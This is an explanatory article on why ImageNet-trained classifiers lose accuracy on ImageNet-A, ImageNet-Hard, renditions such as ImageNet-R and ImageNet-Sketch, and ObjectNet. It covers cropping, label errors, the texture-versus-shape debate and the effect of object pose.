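ImageNet-Hard clearly shows the ranking problem. CLIP, the model used to filter its images, scored 1.86% on it and AlexNet scored 7.34%, although CLIP is almost 19 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scored only 2.02%. A model with the same design as CLIP but different training data scored 15.60%, so architecture alone does not explain CLIP's low score. The best result in the original study was 39.00%, from EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student training. Newer models score higher, but CLIP's score still cannot be fairly compared with theirs.

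### Cropping to the object

Zooming to fixed positions can miss the object or cut it in half. In an earlier experiment, Li, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a box around the labelled object in each ImageNet-A photograph (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). The volunteers removed 127 photographs that contained several classes or in which they could not recognise the object. The researchers then cropped the remaining 7,373 to the boxes.

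| Model | Full photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a method that includes images with computed perturbations in training. The gain for the stronger models is smaller but still substantial, so giving the filter model new views does not fully explain it.

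Cropping removes the background, but resizing the crop to the model's usual input size also enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops into five groups by size and gave each group an input size that kept the objects close to their original scale. ResNet-50 then scored 16.94%. By this estimate, removing the background accounts for about 17 points of its gain and enlarging the object for the other 8. Scale mattered most for small objects. In one group of these, with 868 images, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

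Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the object without help. They trained object detectors, which locate and name objects, on ImageNet images with bounding boxes. A detector built on a ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31% on the full ImageNet-A photographs. The same ResNeXt-101 scored 7.43% as an ordinary classifier, even after further training at the detector's higher resolution.

Many images remained hard after cropping, and Li and colleagues used these to build ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 images in which the object is reasonably large and ResNet-50 still fails. They adjusted each crop so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is typical for its class in ImageNet. The best model, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, scored 49.57%, while two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. These images are harder for people than ImageNet-A as a whole, where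 Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. But clutter and small objects can't easily explain the gap of 27 to 30 points between people and the best model.

### Wrong labels and photographs with several objects

A model's correct answer also counts as an error when the label is wrong. Adversarial filtering can collect such cases, because good models will consistently give answers that don't match a wrong label. In Guo's test of 66 classifiers, 61% of the images that counted as errors for every classifier were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all validation images.

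Guo took the correct labels from ReImageNet, a new set of annotations for ImageNet's validation images that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) presented in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. A trained team drew boxes around the noticeable objects in the images, with models suggesting possible labels. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any ImageNet-1K class.

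The following formula describes how a filter changes the share of wrong labels:

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

When Guo applied the ImageNet-A rule to validation images of the 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from $\pi = 6.5\%$ before filtering to $\theta = 24.1\%$ afterwards. A fraction $f = 2.3\%$ of all the images passed the filter, so the share of wrongly labelled images that passed was $c = \theta f/\pi$, or about 8.5%. Only about 1.9% of the correctly labelled images passed, so a wrong label made an image more than four times as likely to enter the filtered set.

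ImageNet-A seems to have far fewer wrong labels than this, probably because the students checked every image. Guo had one annotator examine 200 of its photographs without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could decide on 140 and judged 10% of those labels wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. That is close to the rates for ordinary ImageNet images, and not measurably higher.

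The estimate is uncertain because it depends on one annotator's judgement and 60 photographs were unclear. It would be 7% if all 60 labels were counted as correct and 37% if all were counted as wrong. The annotator also missed some known errors in a control test, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14%. Two vision-language models that Guo used as judges both judged the label wrong in only 4.0% of 600 photographs, but they caught just one of the errors the annotator had found. Guo also cites a lower bound of 5.8%, which Volkov and colleagues derived from the agreement between two strong models.

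Photographs with several objects are a related problem. The students who selected the images missed some of these. Li and colleagues' volunteers later removed 127 photographs, including one with both a pug and a Rottweiler. Those 127 are only 1.7% of the dataset, and some of them had other faults. Objects from outside the 200 classes are more common. Taesiri and colleagues used an object detector with a vocabulary of 1,203 object names and found significantly more objects per photograph in ImageNet-A than in ordinary ImageNet images. Such objects can mislead a classifier, though they don't make the label wrong.

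ImageNet-Hard has a more serious label problem. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of its labels were wrong. Guo matched about half of the images to ImageNet's validation set and found that 32% of those with a clear annotation had no correct label. Correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3% on images that contained a known class. The model gained credit for some answers but lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label.

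### How much of the drop each factor explains

Selection explains why ImageNet-A contains only hard images. Only 11.0% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs passed the first filter, so a random sample of the downloads would have been much easier for the two filter models. Selection therefore accounts for most of the gap between these two models' ordinary accuracy and their score on ImageNet-A. It does not explain why models misclassify the selected images, but the other factors help to explain this.

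ResNet-50 drops by about 90 points, and cropping to the object recovers 25 of them, or 28% of the drop. Removing the background accounts for about 19% of the drop and enlarging the object for 9%. Enlarging the centre gains 14 points, but this is largely another measure of the same effect, so adding it to the 25 would count much of the gain twice. For EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp, cropping recovers 15 of roughly 45 points, or about a third.

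If 10% of the labels are wrong, as Guo estimates, wrong labels could account for at most 10 of the 90 points that ResNet-50 loses, or 11% of the drop. The true contribution is probably smaller, because 6.5% of the labels for ordinary images of the same classes are also wrong. Even if wrong labels account for all 10 points, framing and labels together leave about 55 points, or 60% of the drop, unexplained. Much of the rest probably comes from the objects themselves, which may be partly hidden or have an unusual shape, pose or texture.

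## Why do drawings and paintings defeat models trained on photographs?

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K classifies about 36% of ImageNet-R and 23% of ImageNet-Sketch correctly. Adversarial filtering can't explain these low scores, because nobody used a model's errors to choose the images in either dataset. The best-known explanation is that networks like this one identify objects mainly by texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, which drawings leave out and other renditions replace. Later experiments support only part of this explanation.

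### How the tests were made

PACS, an earlier and much smaller test, comes from research on domain generalisation. A domain is one kind of image, such as photographs or sketches, and the aim is to build a model that works on a domain it wasn't trained on. Previous tests had mostly compared photographs from different cameras or collections. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, argued that this was too easy and had little practical use, since anyone who needs more photographs can collect them. Sketches and works in a particular artistic style are scarcer. PACS has seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. Researchers usually train a model on three of the domains and test it on the fourth.

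Wang and colleagues designed ImageNet-Sketch to match ImageNet's validation set in size and classes. They started with 100 search results for each class and cleaned them by hand, which included removing pictures of similar but different classes. Researchers can test any ImageNet classifier on ImageNet-Sketch without further training.

ImageNet-R has fewer classes but many more media. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 classes partly by how easily they could find renditions, which are more common for "strawberry" than for "radiator". Crowd workers looked through the results of a query such as "lighthouse cartoon" and selected the renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then removed wrong labels and pictures that showed several classes. Hendrycks and colleagues also included line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, leaving out the mirrored copies, some entirely black images and a "pirate ship"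 class that contained the wrong pictures. Because the two sets share drawings, scores on them are not fully independent.

DomainNet provides enough renditions to train on as well as to test with. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected about 600,000 images of 345 classes in six domains: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick drawings. For the first five, they downloaded 1.2 million search results. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking them, and an image stayed only if two annotators accepted it, which left 423,500. The quick drawings, 500 per class, came from players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*

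### Scores on photographs and renditions

Taesiri and colleagues tested several ImageNet-trained models on the same three sets of images.

| Model | ImageNet photographs (1,000 classes) | ImageNet-Sketch (1,000 classes) | ImageNet-R (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 10.05% | 21.10% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 16.78% | 26.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 19.41% | 32.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 22.91% | 35.39% |
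| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 26.83% | 41.29% |

The photographs and ImageNet-Sketch cover the same classes, so the ResNet-50's scores on them can be compared directly. Its accuracy on the sketches is only 30% of its accuracy on the photographs. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which makes the task easier, so the fair comparison is with ordinary photographs of those same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 classified 92.1% of those photographs correctly, but only 36.1% of ImageNet-R.

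These scores are still far above chance, which is 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.5% on ImageNet-R. A model's accuracy on photographs doesn't fully determine its accuracy on renditions. VGG-16 is slightly more accurate than ResNet-18 on photographs but less accurate on both sets of renditions, and the vision transformer is more accurate than the ResNet-50 on renditions although the two score the same on photographs.

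Poor framing explains less of the failure on drawings and paintings than on ImageNet-A, which has a much stronger centre bias. When Taesiri and colleagues combined a model's predictions over enlarged views, its accuracy on the two sets of renditions fell. Even when they counted an image as correct if the ResNet-50 classified any of 324 views correctly, it reached only 47.64% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 96.78% on ImageNet photographs.

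Image-text encoders do much better on renditions. The version of CLIP in the same study was no more accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, but scored 87.74% on ImageNet-R and 58.23% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its web training data probably included many renditions.

### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether texture matters more than overall shape to a convolutional neural network (CNN). Many researchers had assumed instead that a CNN combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

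They first removed texture by turning photographs of objects on white backgrounds into black silhouettes and edge drawings. There were 160 photographs, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The networks recognised the silhouettes much less often than people did, and the difference was even larger for the edge drawings. But these images also look unlike anything in the training data, so the result couldn't show that the missing texture caused the errors.

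Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images that look more like photographs but contain contradictory evidence, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, which relies on the internal features of a trained network. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$, the Gram matrix of a layer is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

An entry is large when features $i$ and $j$ tend to respond in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix describes texture through which features occur together, regardless of where they occur. Style transfer changes an image's pixels step by step until its features resemble those of the photograph that supplies the shape and its Gram matrices resemble those of the image that supplies the texture.

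The textures came from 48 images, three per category. Some were close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no typical surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then made five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded from the results the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

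Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limits further visual processing. They then clicked on one of 16 icons to show which object they had seen. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
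|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

For the cat with elephant skin, the ResNet-50's three most probable answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur) and black swan. Another ten people often chose the shape even though the researchers had told them to ignore it and click on the texture. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along an object's silhouette instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

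### Training on stylised images

The preference for texture might come from the design of convolutional networks or from the images they learn from. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly preserves the object's overall shape, but the local texture no longer predicts the class.

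A network succeeded on an image if the correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs but only 16.4% on stylised ones. Trained on the stylised images instead, it scored 79.0% on stylised images and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, with no further training on the photographs. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture was the same, so the training images must be responsible for much of the network's preference for shape or texture.

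Results from BagNets help explain why ordinary ImageNet encourages this preference. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that examines an image in small patches and can't use the spatial relations between distant parts. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still reached 70.0% on ImageNet by the same measure, but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even when trained on it. Small patches are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs, so a network can do well on ImageNet without learning much else.

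Stylised training also helps with sketches. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020), an AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 17.62% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 10.28% for an ordinary AlexNet. The paper's own method, which passes training images through filters with random weights to disturb their local texture, reached 18.09% without any paintings. On PACS, *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) reports that stylising the training images improved on earlier methods in all four domains, most of all on sketches.

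### Penalising local predictive power

Wang and colleagues tried to discourage the use of local cues without changing the training images. Their method, patch-wise adversarial regularization, adds a small side classifier to an early layer of the network. At each position in that layer, the side classifier predicts the class of the whole image from the features there, which depend on only a small patch. If it succeeds, that patch alone is enough to identify the class.

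Let $g$ be the early part of the network, $f$ the rest and $h$ the side classifier, and let $\ell$ be the usual classification loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and an early layer with $m \times n$ positions, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{side}} = \frac{\lambda}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(x)_{ij}),\,y\big), \qquad L_{\text{main}} = \ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) - L_{\text{side}}$$

Training adjusts $h$ to lower $L_{\text{side}}$, so that the side classifier learns to use whatever local clues exist. At the same time, it adjusts $f$ and $g$ to lower $L_{\text{main}}$. Because of the minus sign, this pushes $g$ towards features from which the side classifier can't predict the class, while $f$ must still predict it correctly by combining features from many positions. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is "adversarial" only in the sense that the two classifiers are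 trained with opposing objectives, and it involves no perturbation attack.

Wang and colleagues took a trained AlexNet and trained it further on ImageNet with the penalty. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.04% to 13.06%. The model corrected 1,617 of its earlier errors but made 1,098 new ones, so the net gain was small. On PACS, the penalty helped most with sketches. The table compares results with the penalty to the published AlexNet baseline, and each row gives results for a domain left out of training.

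| Domain tested | AlexNet | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Paintings | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| Cartoons | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Sketches | 54.0% | 62.6% |

Some of the ImageNet-Sketch images that the new network classified correctly suggest why the original AlexNet got them wrong. AlexNet had mistaken a stethoscope for a hook, a tricycle for a safety pin and an Afghan hound for a mop. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had relied on the curve of the stethoscope, part of the tricycle's frame and the hound's fur. Of these, only the fur is a texture. The penalty can also discard useful details, as when the new network mistook three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, for crossword puzzles.

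### What raised accuracy on ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies, including their own, DeepAugment. It passes each training photograph through a network that normally outputs a similar image, such as one for compressing pictures or increasing their resolution. DeepAugment randomly alters this network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign, which distorts the picture but usually leaves the object recognisable. The classifier then trains on both the distorted pictures and the originals.

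| Version of the ResNet-50 | Photographs of the same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet-1K only | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| With adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| With added attention modules | 93.0% | 36.8% |
| After pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% |
| With random speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% |
| With AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| With style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% |
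| With DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

The best combination raised accuracy on renditions by 10.7 points, with almost no loss on photographs. It also raised the accuracy of a larger network, a ResNeXt-101, from 42.5% to 52.1%. A variant of DeepAugment that distorts the pictures with random-weight networks instead of trained ones still brought the ResNet-50 to 42.4%.

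Style transfer added 5.4 points on renditions, though it had barely changed the score on ImageNet-A. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K added only 1.1 points, compared with about nine on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues take the success of augmentation, which often distorts textures, as support for the texture account. Results on another of their datasets strengthen the case. Style transfer did not help models trained on photographs of North American shop fronts to classify French ones, which differ more in architecture and design than in texture.

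### Does the texture account predict the right errors?

If texture is the main problem, different media should cause different errors. Line drawings should be especially hard because they have almost no texture. Cartoons should be harder than paintings, because they tend to replace an object's surface with flat colour, while paintings often imitate it. Embroidery has a strong texture of its own, so it should make a network more likely to predict classes such as "dishrag", much as the elephant skin texture led to the cat being classified as an elephant.

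The PACS results only partly fit this explanation. Sketches were the hardest domain for AlexNet, but it did equally well on paintings and cartoons. These results are weak evidence for or against it, because the network was trained on the other three domains before each test, and the sketches also lack colour. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues give one score for all media, so the prediction about embroidery remains untested.

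The account also implies that weakening a network's reliance on texture should remove most of its errors on renditions, but the remedies fall well short of that. The ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R is 56 points lower than on photographs of the same classes. Style transfer recovers about a tenth of this difference, and DeepAugment with AugMix about a fifth. It is also unclear whether these gains come from weaker reliance on texture, since an ordinarily trained 152-layer ResNet scores 41.3%, about the same as the 50-layer network with style transfer.

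### Removing one cue at a time

A network that follows texture when shape and texture conflict might still not need texture to recognise ordinary objects. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and raise several objections to the cue-conflict test. Its textures contain small shapes, such as the individual bottles in a picture of many bottles. The textures cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more space in the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

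In their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and this time they chose from written category names. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each observer kept.

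| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends far more on local shape than on texture. Modern training, with more varied augmentation and longer schedules, greatly reduces that dependence, and CLIP comes closest to people.

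However, the comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair. The researchers' measurements show that the filter left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Removing all the texture might have reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy by much more than a fifth.

Even so, these results make it less likely that missing texture alone defeats models on sketches. The ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with smoothed textures and 92% without colour, but only 30% on ImageNet-Sketch. Part of the difference arises because the texture and colour tests used 16 broad categories and mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. But a drawing also changes local shape, because it replaces the boundary between two surfaces with a line, and the artist may simplify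 or exaggerate the parts. A network that relies on local shapes from photographs could fail for this reason too, which would fit AlexNet's confusion of a stethoscope with a hook.

### How reliable is the shape-bias score?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether cue-conflict images reliably measure a preference for shape or texture. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes or textures in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people can't agree on which texture an image shows, an answer that doesn't match the texture label is weak evidence of which cue they prefer.

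The shape-bias formula also ignores answers that match neither cue. A model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The usual test lets networks choose only among the 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks trained on ImageNet choose among all its classes, the answers matched the shape in 4% of cases, the texture in 21%, and neither in about three quarters.

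Their replacement test has 6,000 images that show either a shape or a texture, from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberry. It scores each cue separately by the rank $r_i$ that a model gives the correct class for image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

The score depends on where the model ranks the correct class: first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and hundredth as 1/100. On this test, the standard ResNet-50 is almost equally sensitive to texture and shape, with texture making up 0.49 of the total, whereas its texture preference on the cue-conflict images is 0.77. The OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, pretrained on web-scale image collections, lean towards shape.

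The new test never shows both cues in the same image, so its results don't rule out the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues observed. A network could be equally sensitive to each cue and still follow texture whenever the two disagree.

Networks with adversarial training strongly prefer shape on the cue-conflict test, but the new test finds no significant change in their preference. If the cue-conflict result is right, the texture account predicts that these networks should do better on renditions. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.1% to 31.4%, which seems to favour the new test. But accuracy on photographs fell even more, so the network kept 42% of its accuracy when it went from photographs to renditions, slightly more than the 39% kept by the ordinary ResNet-50.

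A simpler explanation is that ImageNet's photographs-only rule left these models with hardly any renditions to learn from. The extra images in ImageNet-21K barely helped on ImageNet-R, whereas pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures raised the ResNeXt-101's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. Instagram users post many drawings and other artworks, but Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't inspect the training images, so they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R still tested that network on a new kind of image.

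## What happens when everyday objects are photographed in unusual poses and places?

Models trained on ImageNet-1K also lose much of their accuracy on plain photographs of household objects in unusual poses and settings. The main test of this is ObjectNet, a controlled test set designed by Barbu and colleagues. In most datasets, chairs stand upright in typical rooms because that is how people photograph them, and a model can rely on this pattern. ObjectNet weakens such patterns by assigning each object's pose and setting at random.

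ObjectNet has two advantages over ImageNet-A. It uses no filter model, and it records the conditions assigned to each photograph, so researchers can look for the cause of an error.

### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues began with 420 common household objects. They dropped those that were hard to move, unsafe, confusing, private or rare, such as beds, fire alarms and golf clubs, which left 313 classes. Workers on Mechanical Turk then photographed their own belongings with a phone app:

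1. The worker picked an available object from ten short descriptions. The app showed no example picture, so as not to suggest a particular kind of chair or teapot. Forks and spoons were exceptions and came with rough sketches.
2. The app assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations.
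3. An animation showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position.
4. The worker posed the object, lined it up with the same box on the camera screen and took the picture.

In total, 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which 50,000 passed the checks. In 23% of the photographs, workers without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Another 20% came from workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues told the checkers to be permissive, so they wouldn't remove a photograph just because the object was hard to recognise.

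The control is approximate. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees, and some objects won't stay in every position. Workers also chose where in the room to put the object and how much clutter to leave around it. There are 600 combinations of room, camera angle and rotation but only about 160 photographs per class, so most combinations are missing for a typical class.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to tune the parameters of any model. Anyone who posts individual images online must keep the thin red border that Barbu and colleagues put around each one. The border marks the image as part of a test set in case it turns up in a collection of training images. Testers must remove the border before they run a model.

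### The drop of 40 to 45 points

ObjectNet has 18,574 photographs in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet-1K. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained models on these photographs, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018). Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's images of the same classes. The drop was about as large when they accepted the right class anywhere in a model's top five guesses. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap between the datasets didn't shrink. Models pretrained on web-scale data have since scored far higher on ObjectNet.

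ResNet-152 classified 29% of the photographs correctly. It did well on plungers, safety pins and drills (60% to 80%) and badly on plates, pitchers and French presses (under 5%). To see which conditions caused the errors, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms, rotations and camera angles from best to worst for each class, then averaged over the classes. The gap in accuracy between best and worst was about 20 points for rotation and about 15 each for room and camera angle. When they kept only the better conditions, accuracy rose nearly to its ImageNet level.

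However, ranking the conditions separately for each class produces a gap even if they make no difference. A class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. If the model's true accuracy were 29% in every room, its measured accuracy in each would vary by chance with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.071$$

or 7.1 points. The best of four rooms would then be ahead of the worst by about 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 15 points, which is the whole reported gap. For the three camera angles, the same calculation gives about 10 of the 15 points. The true chance gaps are somewhat smaller, because accuracy differs widely between classes, but they are still large. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence about how much each condition matters, and choosing the better conditions afterwards partly means choosing the lucky ones.

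Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on some of its photographs.

| Training photographs per class | Accuracy on shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, eight training images per class typically added about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its controls, not because its photographs have an unfamiliar look that a model could quickly adjust to. But they retrained only the last layer, which left the earlier features unchanged. The experiment shows that the features learned from ImageNet were a poor basis for recognising these objects. Retraining the whole network might have helped more.

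### Cluttered scenes

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that Barbu and colleagues had tested the models on whole scenes, although the models had learned from ImageNet photographs, which often show a single object. A model that outputs "table" for a photograph of a teapot on a table may have correctly recognised the table. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs and ran six models on the boxed regions alone.

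The fuller analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), gives two estimates of the effect. Accuracy on the boxes was 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published for whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than the scores Borji's own code produced for whole photographs. The estimates differ because Borji's whole-photograph scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had combined predictions from several altered versions of each image. For bananas, boxing raised accuracy from 26.88% to 70.3%.

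Cropping photographs to the object's bounding box recovers between about a fifth and two fifths of the drop in accuracy, by the more cautious estimate, and leaves a drop of 25 to 35 points. Borji calculates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores. Borji agrees with Barbu and colleagues that ObjectNet is much harder than ImageNet.

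Barbu and colleagues and Borji disagree about how cluttered ObjectNet's photographs are. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as centred and rarely hidden, with many uncluttered backgrounds, and Taesiri and colleagues' zoom study also found a centre bias. Borji thinks the scenes contain more objects than ImageNet's but didn't count them. Cropping a photograph to the object's bounding box, as Borji did, removes the background but also enlarges the object, as cropping did on ImageNet-A. Borji didn't separate the two effects.

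Unfamiliarity with clutter only partly explains why boxing helps. In another experiment, Borji trained and tested a small ResNet on the same kind of picture each time, using ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. It scored 66.9% on whole scenes, even after training on them, compared with 78% on boxes and 80.3% on objects cut out along their outlines.

Object detectors, which are designed to find objects in scenes, also score much lower on ObjectNet than on COCO. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors on 5,875 boxed ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes that COCO also has. The measure was average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and falls when it makes false detections. For large objects, which make up nearly all of the ObjectNet sample, EfficientDet fell from 64.8 on COCO to 24.7 on ObjectNet,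 and DetectoRS from 65.2 to 21.8. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because only one object per photograph had a box, so a correct detection of another object could count as false.

Some of the remaining errors are also excusable. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, easily confused classes (such as bath towels and dishrags), and objects that people could identify only after looking carefully. In a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in the scenes with about 95% accuracy. Their consistent mistakes involved unusual examples of a class or objects seen from angles that hid their shape. But they saw whole scenes without a time limit, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how well people recognize the isolated objects.

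### What ObjectNet does not control

The photographs differ from ImageNet's in more than room, rotation and camera angle. Workers took them with their own phones, often in dim light, whereas many ImageNet pictures were taken by people who wanted to share them online. The workers photographed objects they owned, which may be of kinds that ImageNet seldom shows. Some objects are shown held in a hand more often than others, and some classes tend to have particular colours. All the objects are indoor items that a person can lift, so the results may not apply to animals or vehicles.

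Most importantly, a photograph of an object in an unusual pose usually has no matching photograph of the same object upright, in the same light and against the same background. A comparison with ImageNet therefore measures the combined effect of differences in object, pose, lighting and background. To isolate the effect of pose, several researchers have used images rendered by computer from three-dimensional models. They can turn the object and keep everything else the same, though the images are somewhat less realistic.

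### Rendered objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, selected 30 detailed 3D models of things found in traffic, including 20 vehicles. They drew each one on a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. To change the pose, they rotated every corner point $v$ of the model's surface and then shifted it:

$$v' = R_y R_p R_r\, v + T$$

The matrices stand for yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or backwards) and roll (tipping sideways), and $T$ moves the object within the camera's view. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified 83.23% of the renderings correctly when the objects were in ordinary views. When Alcorn and colleagues chose the rotation and position at random, the network was right on only 3.09% of the images of the median object. The renderings' artificial look can't explain this drop, because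 the network did better on the ordinary views than on ImageNet photographs, where its accuracy was 77.45%. Its wrong answers on the random poses covered 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Some of the random positions were distant, making the object small, and most of the correct answers came from objects near the camera. The 3.09% therefore reflects distance as well as rotation. To separate these effects, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object. For each pose, they tried 100 random new values of one setting while holding the others constant. The table gives medians.

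| Setting changed | New poses misclassified | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |
| Distance from camera | 81% | 5.4% in apparent size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

Rotation alone is thus enough to cause most of the errors. However, the starting poses were random ones that the network happened to classify correctly, often with modest confidence (a median of 0.41), so many were probably close to being misclassified already. The small angles in the last column therefore don't mean that a network will misclassify an upright bus after a turn of eight degrees.

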